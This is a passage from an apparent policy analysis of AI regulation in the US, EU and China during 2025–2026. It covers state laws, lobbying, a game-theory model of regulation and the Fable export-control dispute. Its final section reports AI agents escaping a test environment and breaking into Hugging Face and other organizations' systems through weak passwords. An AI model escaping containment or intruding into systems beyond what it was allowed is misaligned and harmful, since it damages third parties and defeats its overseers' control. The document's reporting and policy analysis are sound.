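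Expert advice may also help explain why Newsom changed his mind. In 2024 he asked for rules based on evidence and appointed a group of experts, whose June 2025 report recommended more transparency from frontier developers. SB 53 largely followed that report. By then it was also clearer that Congress would not act, a possibility Newsom had raised in his veto letter. After the veto, Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, said that developers now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", according to Legal Dive.

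### Colorado and Connecticut

Neither Colorado nor Connecticut is home to a leading frontier developer, so neither should have much to lose by regulating AI. In May 2026, however, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one, while Connecticut adopted a broad law over the technology industry's objections.

Colorado's original law shows why the location of developers is too narrow a measure of industry interests. It imposed duties on the companies that make high-risk systems and on those that use them to make important decisions about people. A local bank, hospital or employer might have had to run a risk-management program and assess the effects of software it had bought from someone else. These organizations exist in every state, and legislators know them well. A law like Colorado's can therefore draw opposition from much of the local economy, whereas a frontier law like SB 53 has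 only a few opponents, though they are rich.

When Governor Jared Polis signed the law in May 2024, he wrote that he was concerned about its effect on the industry and urged legislators to revise it before it took effect. In a special session in August 2025, legislators tried to negotiate a replacement with technology companies and consumer groups. The talks collapsed, partly over how to divide liability between the makers and users of AI systems, and the legislature instead postponed the law to 30 June 2026. The approaching date then increased the pressure for a replacement, much as the AI Act's timetable did in Brussels.

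The federal government and xAI had challenged the law in court by then, so business opposition was not the only pressure. But the governor's doubts and the first attempt to rewrite the law both came before the president's December 2025 order against state AI laws, so federal pressure may have affected the result but did not start the retreat.

Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, had also worried about the effect of AI rules on business. His opposition helped stop bills in 2024 and 2025, but he signed one in 2026. The two states may have acted differently because of what their laws required. Colorado had to decide whether to enforce an unusually demanding law, while Connecticut's legislators had spent two years making theirs acceptable to Lamont.

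### Why the EU postponed its high-risk rules

The Commission gave a practical reason for the delay in the Digital Omnibus, which was that European standards for high-risk AI systems were not ready. Under the AI Act, a company that follows an official European standard can presume that its high-risk system meets the corresponding legal requirement. For a requirement such as "an appropriate level of accuracy", the standard would set out what to measure and how. Without one, each company has to interpret the law and may get it wrong. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC were due to finish the standards by April 2025 but missed that deadline.

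In November 2025 the Commission proposed to start the high-risk rules once standards and other support were available, or on a final date at the latest. Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates. The rules for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, moved back 16 months to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, a year to August 2028.

The Commission also presented the delay as part of a wider effort to make Europe more competitive. It estimated that its full package of digital amendments, which also covered data protection and cybersecurity, could save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. Industry had asked for a broader delay. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral, called for a two-year pause in the AI Act covering both the high-risk rules and those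 for general-purpose models. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause. Four months later, the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules but left the main duties for general-purpose models unchanged.

The cost argument predicts this pattern. The high-risk rules burden European manufacturers, banks and employers, while most of the companies under the strictest model rules are American. A government that wanted to help its own industry with the least political damage would have relaxed the high-risk rules and kept the strictest model rules.

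However, the missing standards could also explain this pattern. Model providers had the Code of Practice to follow from July 2025, whereas the makers of high-risk systems had nothing comparable. The two explanations differ over what would have happened if the standards had been ready on time. Industry would still have wanted a delay, but the Commission would have had a much weaker public case for one. The decision to fix the dates slightly favours the industry explanation, because companies will keep the extra time even if the standards bodies finish early.

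Industry may also share responsibility for the missing standards. Companies supply many of the experts who write them, and delays postpone compliance costs for everyone. Csernatoni cites a 2025 analysis by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against business influence in Brussels, which found that a handful of large technology companies dominated the writing of standards on fundamental rights. This is evidence that those companies shaped the content, but not that they slowed the work on purpose. Deliberate delay would have been a strange choice, since companies also complained about legal uncertainty.

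In November 2025, 127 civil society groups and trade unions opposed the digital package that includes the Omnibus as a rollback of fundamental rights. Before the Commission published its proposal, Csernatoni had argued that looser rules would do little for European AI, because the real obstacles are a lack of investment, divided national markets and dependence on American cloud companies. Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold nearly 70% of the European cloud market, and the largest European provider holds 2%. If she is right, the delay saves European companies some paperwork but does not help them catch up.

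The delay also fits poorly with Paul's account. The rules on high-risk systems were supposed to make buyers trust European AI, and those are the rules the EU postponed. Either the Commission no longer believed that a reputation for trustworthiness would help sell European AI, or it had come to consider lower costs more urgent than trust.

### What companies spend on influence

Companies and associations declare their lobbying spending in the EU's Transparency Register. In October 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory added up the digital industry's declarations and found a total of €151 million a year, up from €113 million two years earlier. Meta alone declared €10 million. These sums cover all of the industry's lobbying, including on competition law, privacy and online content, so they overstate what it spent on AI. The same group counted 97 meetings on AI between senior Commission officials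 and outside organizations in 2023, 84 of them with companies or trade associations.

In the United States, companies report their federal lobbying to Congress. OpenAI's spending rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024 and about $3 million in 2025. Anthropic also spent about $3 million in 2025. Meta spent more than $24 million in 2024, on many subjects. The specialist AI developers' spending has grown quickly but is still small by Washington's standards.

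Election spending was already much larger before the first primaries of the 2026 campaign. Leading the Future, a political committee that may raise unlimited sums if it does not coordinate with candidates, said it raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and it wants a single national framework for AI. Meta committed about $65 million to its own committees for state elections. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards.

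| Payer or group | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Digital industry in Brussels | €151 million a year | EU lobbying on all subjects |
| Leading the Future | $125 million | Money raised for elections in 2025 |
| Meta | About $65 million | Committees for state elections |
| Anthropic | $20 million | Gift to Public First Action |

The committee's first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Attacking one sponsor can warn others, so the money may influence bills that never come to a vote, which makes its effect hard to measure. The visible results are mixed, because the industry's preferred moratorium failed in the Senate.

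Companies also lobby with economic forecasts. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), the trade group that opposed Connecticut's law, estimates that displacing state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. This is a gain to the Treasury, though it is sometimes taken for a gain to the whole economy. About $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue, which Broadband Breakfast traces to the CCIA's assumption that companies would adopt AI faster under one national rule. The estimate is right only if state laws slow adoption considerably, a federal law removes that obstacle, and faster adoption raises productivity and taxable income by as much as the CCIA assumes. The CCIA's chief economist chose those assumptions, and no independent body has confirmed them. The estimate also excludes any benefit to residents from harms the state laws prevent.

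### Why some developers support regulation

California is the hardest case for the view that governments regulate according to where the companies are. It hosts most of the leading developers, yet in September 2025 it became the first state with a statute on frontier AI safety. The finding of Tallberg and colleagues partly explains this, since places with a strong AI industry also have more people who have thought about its risks. California has the researchers, advocacy groups and worried employees as well as the companies. It also risks less by regulating developers than a small state would, because they cannot easily give up a market of nearly 40 million people.

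Even so, California passed a law that the companies could accept. Industry interests therefore explain the law's strictness better than its timing.

Some companies supported SB 53, including Anthropic, which endorsed it shortly before the legislature passed it. One possible reason is concern about risk. A developer that fears a catastrophe may want to take precautions but worry that less careful competitors will overtake it, and a law that binds them all removes that disadvantage. Anthropic's conduct in 2025 fits this explanation fairly well. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, although the ban would have spared his company the cost of complying with them.

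Other companies mainly want uniform rules. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (May 2026) reported that large technology firms were increasingly lobbying for one federal standard to preempt state laws. They have reason to hurry. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a policy group skeptical of regulation, said that "the longer you wait, the harder it gets to do preemption". In August 2025, OpenAI made a related request, asking Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. A company can make such a request whether or not it thinks the rules are useful.

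Reason's *Leaving AI Regulation to the States Could Strangle AI* suggests that Anthropic may be calling for regulation to gain an advantage over smaller rivals. It argues that established companies have large legal departments that can cope with many different state laws, while start-ups do not. Economists have found this effect in other industries, and it is a reasonable objection to a broad law that applies to small firms.

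This explanation is much less convincing for the frontier laws. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both reserve their fullest duties for large developers. A start-up that builds an application on someone else's model has almost no duties under either. Any advantage Anthropic gains is more likely to be over companies of similar size. It has had a published safety framework since 2023, so a duty to publish one adds little work, while a competitor without one has to write it and then follow it.

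A company may have all three motives at once, and public statements are not enough to tell them apart. Developers' responses to Trahan's November rewrite of the FRONTIER Act could help, because the bill would add federal duties for developers while leaving stricter state laws in force. A developer that supported it could not be doing so to get uniform rules. When Broadband Breakfast previewed the debate on 29 November, it was still unclear whether CCIA would accept a federal minimum of this kind.

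## Rivalry between states and national security as the explanation

A government may also have its own reasons for regulating developers lightly. If its leaders believe that AI will decide which country is richest and best armed, they will see a rule that slows their companies as help for a rival, whether or not the companies object. According to this explanation, competition with China determines how quickly the United States regulates AI, while the EU, which has few developers in the race, bases its policy on a fear of depending on whoever wins.

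### Dominance and dependence

Vice President JD Vance gave the American view at an international AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. GZERO Media's *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025) reports that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety, and warned that too much regulation "could kill a transformative industry". He thought the future of AI would be won by building power plants and chip factories, not "by hand-wringing about safety", a remark quoted in The Washington Times (2025).

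The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) argues that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem "will set global AI standards and reap broad economic ...". If so, coming second is much worse than coming first, and even a short delay is harmful. The plan therefore calls for removing "bureaucratic red tape" and for steering federal AI money away from states with burdensome rules. Officials are also to evaluate the national security risks of frontier models, protect American technology from theft and gather intelligence on foreign AI projects. The race explanation predicts this combination of few general duties for developers and an active government wherever a model could help an enemy.

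The EU's counterpart is the AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025. It aims to at least triple the EU's data center capacity within five to seven years and to raise €20 billion for "AI gigafactories", very large computing centers for training models. In *What drives the divide in transatlantic AI strategy?*, Chhangani and Kumar (2025) note that the EU's plan hardly refers to China. They count about 40 large foundation models from the United States, 15 from China and three from the EU, which makes less than 10% of the world's semiconductors.

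European governments had reason to worry about access to American technology before President Trump took office. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which limited the number of advanced chips that many EU countries could import. The Trump administration dropped the rule, and the EU then promised in a trade agreement to buy $40 billion of American chips. In the short run, Europe can build its own AI only by buying more from the United States.

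Fear of dependence explains this spending well, along with the Commission's June 2026 proposal to favor European suppliers in sensitive public contracts. A government that only wanted to cut costs for business would not restrict which cloud services a ministry may buy. But dependence explains less about the AI Act. A government that relies on foreign models might regulate them strictly, because law is its only control over them, or leniently, for fear of losing access.

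### A game between two governments

A simple game shows how two governments could end up without regulation even though both would prefer it. In the game, the United States and China each decide once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to regulate their frontier developers. The table gives one government's payoffs, and the other faces the same choice. The numbers are illustrative, and higher is better.

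| | Rival regulates | Rival does not regulate |
|---|---|---|
| Government regulates | 3 | 0 |
| Government does not regulate | 4 | 1 |

If its rival regulates, a government gets a payoff of 3 by regulating too and 4 by racing ahead. If its rival races ahead, it gets 0 by regulating and 1 by racing. Racing is better in both cases, so both governments race and each gets 1, although both would prefer the 3 they would get by both regulating. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can arise even if neither government is reckless or takes orders from industry.

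Now suppose that serious incidents cut the lone racer's gain from 4 to 2. If its rival regulates, a government now does better by regulating too, because it gets 3 instead of 2, so mutual regulation becomes stable. Mutual inaction also remains stable, because a government that regulates alone still gets 0 instead of 1.

Each government's choice then depends on what it expects the other to do. If it thinks the rival will regulate with probability p, the average payoff is 3p from regulating and 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, from not regulating. Regulating is better only if p is above one half. So even when incidents make an agreement possible, the two sides may not reach one if each thinks the other is unlikely to regulate.

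The first result assumes that racing alone beats regulating together (4 against 3) and that regulating alone is worse than joining the race (0 against 1). The second assumption is more doubtful, because a safety rule protects a country from its own companies' models even if no other country adopts one. If this protection raised the lone regulator's payoff from 0 to 2, the stable outcome of the original game would be for one country to regulate and the other not to. Publishing a safety plan also takes a developer so little time that requiring it may not put the country behind at all.

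The game also assumes that each government decides only once. If the two governments instead choose repeatedly, and any cheating ends their cooperation for good, then under the original payoffs a government that cheats gains 1 immediately and loses 2 in every later round. Mutual regulation can then last if each government values every round at least a third as much as the one before. But each must be able to see whether the other is cheating, which is hard when developers train and test models in private data centers.

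Finally, the game treats each country as one player, so it cannot represent conflict within a country. California and Illinois regulated frontier developers while the White House was trying to stop states from doing so.

### Voluntary tests and the clearance scheme

The US federal government has no statute on frontier models, so it has relied on agreements with developers and on security laws written for other purposes. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, can test a model only if the developer agrees, and it cannot stop a release. The office was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when the Trump administration renamed it. According to National Law Review, its evaluations concentrate on cybersecurity, critical infrastructure, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

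In early May 2026 the administration considered going much further by requiring developers to get government clearance before releasing certain frontier models. The discussions came after Anthropic had shown Claude Mythos Preview to a limited audience, withholding wide release because the model was so good at finding weaknesses in software. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, compared the idea to the Food and Drug Administration's review of new products.

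No compulsory requirements resulted. Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) reports that the White House had invited AI executives to the signing of an executive order in late May but abruptly postponed it. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) attributes the postponement to concern that the order could make the United States less competitive in AI.

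President Trump signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. Under the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), developers may voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their hacking ability. Under Section 3(c), the order cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or clearance.

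The postponement is the best evidence that the race argument changes decisions, but its effect was probably modest. Lennett calls the May draft nearly identical to the signed order, so officials had apparently dropped compulsory clearance before the postponement. The clearest change afterward was the period of government access, which fell from 90 days to 30, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Some industry officials had wanted 14 days, so lobbying could explain the cut as well as the race argument does.

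### The legal power behind the June 2026 suspension

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with added safeguards against its use for hacking. Three days later, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a license before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or the more restricted Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreigners abroad and in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Bloomberg News' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality at short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone.

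Lutnick used export control law rather than the executive order of 2 June. He sent an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department impose a license requirement on one company without first issuing a public rule. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the department had often sent such letters to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

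Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies the two provisions the letter cites. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations, concerns items that could reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick named the same danger, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the power to impose interim controls before.

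It is doubtful that these laws cover the use of a model over the internet, where a user sends a question and receives an answer while the model stays on the company's servers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the department had issued three advisory opinions, the last in 2014, that did not treat remote access to software as an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power. It is also odd to use a provision about Chinese and Russian military intelligence to bar a Canadian office worker from using a model. An American company with employees in Canada sued on 23 June.

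The two sides also disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that amounted to the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that Anthropic had refused to fix the safeguards or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the method had found only minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions.

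Politics may also explain why the government acted against Anthropic. Earlier in 2026, the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) cites reports that the government had no plans to control other models with similar hacking ability. If fear of foreign intelligence services were the only motive, the makers of those models should have received letters too. But Anthropic was not the only company under pressure. On 26 June, at the government's request, another developer released its new models to a small group of partners first.

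That day the Commerce Department also let selected organizations use Mythos 5 again. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the new letter recorded Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on standards and releases for both models. Just over three weeks earlier, the executive order had made such cooperation voluntary. The department then withdrew all the controls, and the public regained access to Fable 5 on 30 June.

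Export law let the US government act within days and without Congress, but it was poorly suited to a dispute about one safeguard. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) argues that the government uses such blunt tools because it has no standard process for evaluating frontier models. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a statute with clear procedures.

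### Chip exports

The United States also controls exports of the advanced chips that developers need to train large AI models. These controls slow foreign developers without imposing safety duties on American ones, so a government that put the AI race first should enforce them strictly.

The evidence for this explanation is mixed. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, the US administration agreed to let the chipmaker sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By 11 May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to licensing records described by Lau and colleagues. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. In June 2026, the same department barred citizens of allied countries from using Fable 5.

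The department tightened its controls in November with an interim rule aimed at Chinese developers that rent restricted chips through data centers in other countries. The leaders of both parties in the House also supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defense bill. Supporters of the chip sales argue that the sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. If they are right, the same rivalry can justify either selling the chips or banning them, and it does not predict which a government will do.

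### Whether the race is a reason or an excuse

An argument this flexible is useful to anyone who already opposes regulation, and the timing of American policy supports the suspicion that opponents have used it this way. The Biden administration faced the same rival and tightened chip controls against China in 2022 and 2023, yet its executive order on AI also required developers of the largest models to report to the government. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal the order, and President Trump did so on his first day in office, although competition with China had not suddenly intensified.

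Some of the administration's arguments have little to do with China. Vance's complaint in Paris that heavy regulation benefits established companies would apply even if the United States had no rival. The Action Plan also calls for removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from a voluntary federal guide to AI risk, a change that would not obviously help American developers compete with Chinese ones.

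China's own rules also count against the race argument. Since August 2023, companies there that offer generative AI to the public have had to meet binding requirements on content, training data and labeling. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must also pass a security assessment and register the algorithm with the authorities. Chinese leaders evidently think they can impose some binding rules without losing the race.

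A defender of the race argument can reply that these Chinese rules mainly protect the Communist Party's control of information. They also exclude models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in China, so they don't directly limit how quickly a Chinese laboratory can train more powerful models. This reply is a fair argument against a rule that would delay training or require permission for it, but a much weaker one against the American state laws, which mostly require developers to publish plans and report incidents.

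Some officials may use the race as a pretext, while others sincerely believe in it. Rivalry convincingly explains the export letter's reference to foreign military intelligence and may explain the order's shorter testing period. It does much less to explain why Washington opposes disclosure rules that cost little to follow, such as those in the Utah bill that the White House helped to defeat.

### The dialogue with China

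In the version of the game with incidents, each government will regulate only if it expects the other to. Talks could help create that expectation. President Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to hold a government dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). On 25 September, during Xi's visit to the United States, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

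ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which differ mainly in what they call the talks. Beijing calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The American name includes "super intelligence", but President Trump uses that term for AI in general because he dislikes the usual one, so the name does not mean that the talks are only about machines far more capable than people.

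In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, the talks are likely to lean toward export controls and other trade matters because they are coordinated mainly by trade negotiators. Bessent's prominent role is consistent with that.

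Neither the United States nor China has promised to regulate its AI developers. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September agreement may be close to the most that current relations allow. He says in *US, China plan AI incident channel*, a report by the US government's international broadcaster VOA, that China is behind but still close enough to believe it can catch up. A country in that position has more to gain from racing than one that has given up.

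Even the incident channel needs some domestic regulation. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expects that one trigger for a warning would be an AI agent breaking into computer systems, as OpenAI's agents did at the software platform Hugging Face in July. He says both governments would first have to require their companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on. California already requires such reports, but Congress has not passed a similar law. In this case, rivalry gives the US government a reason to regulate, since it cannot warn China about an incident that an American company has kept secret.

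### American pressure on European rules

The United States has also tried to change the EU's rules. *Vance rails against 'excessive' regulation at Paris AI summit* (Adamson and Madhani, 2025) described Vance's speech as a rebuke to European efforts to curb AI's risks. The Commission announced the same day that it would withdraw its draft law on AI liability. The announcement was part of its annual work program, which it would have prepared well before he spoke, so the withdrawal may not have been the concession it appears to be.

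The pressure then became more specific. In April 2025 Bloomberg reported that the US mission to the EU had written to the Commission to oppose the draft Code of Practice for general-purpose models. In a joint trade statement that August, both sides promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". The EU also confirmed in the statement that it would not make large online services pay fees to telecommunications companies, though it had no such fees in place. In November Lutnick linked lower American tariffs on steel and aluminum to changes in the EU's digital rules.

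None of this visibly weakened the rules on frontier models. The Commission still published the code and kept to its timetable for those rules. It also fined X €120 million in December 2025 under a different digital law, despite American objections.

The EU postponed its high-risk rules through the Digital Omnibus, but American pressure probably did not determine which rules it relaxed. If it had, the EU would likely have relaxed the duties on frontier models first, because they fall mostly on American companies. The pressure may still have helped Europeans who wanted a delay for their own reasons.

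The Fable suspension may have harmed Washington's aims in Europe. *Lessons Being Learned with Fable* (keepingpacenews) says the suspension confirmed other countries' fear that the US government has a "kill switch" for the models they rely on. CEPA, a research center on transatlantic policy, reports that the decision angered Europeans while Chinese competitors gained ground. The Action Plan calls for allies to build on American technology, but a European bank that lost its model without warning for 18 days has good reason to keep an alternative from another country.

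## Elections and incidents as causes of change

US federal policy on frontier models reversed between 2023 and 2025, although competition with China, the Senate's 60-vote threshold and American regulatory habits stayed much the same. The obvious change was the president. This suggests that the timing of rules depends more on who governs and on recent incidents than on a country's lasting features.

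### Policy windows and focusing events

The classic account of policy timing is John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), based on 247 interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. Kingdon described three largely independent processes: officials notice problems, specialists develop proposals, and the political situation shifts with elections and the public mood. A proposal has a good chance only when all three come together, a moment he called a policy window. Some windows are predictable, such as the start of a new presidency, and others follow a disaster. They close quickly, so the proposals that benefit are usually already written.

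ChatGPT's release in November 2022 had different results in the EU and the United States. European legislators were already considering the AI Act and could add duties for general-purpose models to it. Congress had no bill at a similar stage, so the American response was an executive order, which the next president revoked. The state of legislation in each place can explain these results without any difference in values between Europeans and Americans.

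A policy window is easy to recognize after a law has passed. If nothing passes, a defender of the theory can say that the window closed too soon or that nobody was ready. Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, made part of the idea easier to test in *After Disaster* (1997) by defining focusing events. These are sudden, fairly rare events that cause harm or reveal the possibility of greater harm to an identifiable place or group, and that the public and policymakers learn of at about the same time. Birkland studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that an event mattered more if organized advocates already had proposals to push. Earthquake specialists had a program ready and used each earthquake to promote it, while hurricane policy had few comparable advocates.

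Oil spill legislation is the closest parallel to AI legislation. Congress had argued for more than a decade about who should pay for spills, partly because members disagreed over whether federal law should override stricter state laws. In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska. Seventeen months later the president signed the Oil Pollution Act, which left the stricter state laws in force. At that pace, a federal law prompted by the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face would arrive in December 2027, so the lack of one at the end of 2026 is only weak evidence against the theory that incidents cause regulatory change.

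### What the American states show about party control

US states share the same federal constitution, Congress and president but have different state governments, so comparing them holds the federal system constant. Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024) used this comparison in *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* to study which states adopt AI laws. They listed 181 bills from 2018 to August 2022, of which 27 became law. They estimated how a state's chance of adopting an AI law in a given year varies with its economy, its population and the parties in power.

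States where Democrats controlled both the legislature and the governor's office were more likely to adopt an AI bill. The result is significant only at the 10% level, meaning a pattern this strong would appear up to one time in ten if party control made no difference. The governor's party, the average ideology of the legislators and the state's vote for Donald Trump had no detectable effect on adoption. Party control also did not predict whether legislators introduced AI bills. If it matters, it seems to matter later, when a bill needs votes and a signature.

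The study's more prominent finding is that states adopted fewer AI laws when unemployment and inflation were high. Parinandi and colleagues suspect that legislators did not want to seem preoccupied with AI while voters were worried about jobs and prices. There are reasons to doubt this finding. The study uses the national inflation rate, which is the same for every state in a given year, and the data span only about half a dozen years. Anything else that happened in a high-inflation year could have produced the same result. Unemployment peaked in 2020, when the pandemic also cut many legislative sessions short, and the study controls for time with a linear trend, which cannot account for one abnormal year. In part of the analysis of individual votes, legislators were instead more likely to vote for AI bills when the economy was weak.

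That second analysis covers more than 1,700 votes in 32 final roll calls between 2019 and 2022. Across all the bills, Republicans were about 5% less likely than Democrats to vote yes. More conservative legislators were also less likely to vote yes (a coefficient of −0.074 per point on a scale from roughly −3 to 3). Nearly all of the gap between the parties came from consumer protection bills, where the predicted chance of a yes vote was 99.8% for a Democrat and 84% for a Republican. On other bills, mostly about economic development, the parties did not clearly differ.

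The roll calls probably understate how far the parties disagree. A Republican who votes yes 84% of the time does not generally oppose regulation, but the data leave out every bill that died before a final vote, and leaders seldom schedule a final vote on a bill they expect to lose. The study also reports that AI votes became more partisan over time. However, the formula in its footnotes gives a score of zero both to a unanimous vote and to one that splits perfectly along party lines. Unless the formula is misprinted, the score does not measure conflict between the parties.

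None of these laws concerned frontier developers, because the data end three months before ChatGPT appeared. One bill set rules for how Colorado's state agencies use facial recognition, and another created a partnership between Utah's universities and private companies. The study can show that party control had some influence on early AI laws in general, but not whether the same holds for a law that regulates a handful of very large companies.

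In a more recent study, *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* (Brookings Institution, 2026), Denford, Dawson and colleagues examined 385 AI bills using qualitative comparative analysis. This method looks for combinations of conditions that reliably accompany an outcome, rather than estimating the separate effect of each factor. For example, high income might matter only in states with a Democratic governor, which an average across all states would hide.

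States tended to have many AI bills if they had a Democratic-leaning electorate and a younger population, or a high income and a Democratic governor. California, New York and Illinois, which have all passed frontier laws, have both combinations. States tended to have few bills if they had a Republican-leaning electorate, regardless of other factors, or an older population along with either a low income or a Republican governor. Denford and colleagues conclude that some states choose not to act and others lack the money and staff to do so.

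The study counts bills introduced rather than laws passed, and a single legislator can introduce many bills that never pass. It gives two different periods for its data, January 2023 to October 2025 in one place and the 2025 session in another. It also treats Virginia as having a Republican governor when discussing transparency bills and a Democratic one when discussing governance bills. Virginia elected a Democratic governor in November 2025, after the period the study covers.

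The study's results support the rival explanations at least as much as the one based on elections and incidents. A state's age structure, income and voting habits change slowly, so they may explain why California introduces more bills than Idaho but not why it passed a frontier law in 2025 rather than 2023. The governor's party is the only condition in the study that a single election can change. Utah is one of the conservative states from which the study would predict little legislation, yet a Republican there wrote one of the few bills aimed at frontier developers.

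### The attack on Hugging Face and Birkland's definition

In July 2026, AI agents running on two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where programmers share models and data. More than 700 agents took part, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Days after OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had entered the systems of three organizations during security tests. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents* explains that a configuration error at Anthropic's testing partner had given the models real internet access, and the models got in through weak passwords and poorly protected services.

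The attack was sudden, rare and harmful to an identifiable company, and it suggested that worse harm could follow. It fits the last part of Birkland's definition less well, because the public did not learn of it at the same time as policymakers. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reported that both companies had told the European Commission about their incidents before announcing them. But Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told ECO that the Commission had sometimes learned of incidents from news reports and that companies did not always know what their agents were doing.

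Unlike an oil spill, a break-in by an AI agent may stay secret unless the developer or the victim reports it. Rules on reporting incidents therefore affect how many incidents become focusing events. A government that requires public reports is likely to face more pressure to add other rules.

Organized advocates were ready, as Birkland's findings would require. Before the Commission's enforcement powers began, researchers and civil society groups wrote to urge it to use them "with confidence and resolve". Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, quotes Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the letter. Touzet said the first three to six months would probably shape enforcement for years. She wanted the Commission to focus on the few providers of the most capable models without waiting for a major incident.

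### How the Commission responded

The first European reaction came on 31 July, when Commission officials said they were in contact with both companies and would see whether they needed to follow up more formally. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology firms, had already complained that Europe's response to the attack was "silence".

Two days later the Commission gained the power to investigate and fine model providers. Legislators had set that date in the AI Act in 2024, so the attack did not cause the change. Soares reports that the Commission wanted 38 extra posts for the AI Office to handle its new enforcement tasks, which it had known about for two years, and that the posts still depended on the EU's 2027 budget. News coverage, however, presented the posts as a response to growing AI risks.

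The Commission's first formal requests for information, sent to several developers in August, were general. The incidents had a clearer effect in the autumn. The Commission says it convened a special meeting of its scientific panel on 9 October to discuss models escaping control, the difficulty of monitoring them and the use of AI to build better AI. Virkkunen's remarks at the meeting named incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

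The Commission then wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic specifically about the incidents. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a mid-October Euronews report that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents that the AI Office found insufficient. However, Virkkunen said in Lisbon that specific questions had gone out on 6 November, the Friday before her visit. There were probably two rounds of requests. KultureGeek reports that each company received two and that the Commission had their replies on 24 November, but no official source has confirmed this sequence.

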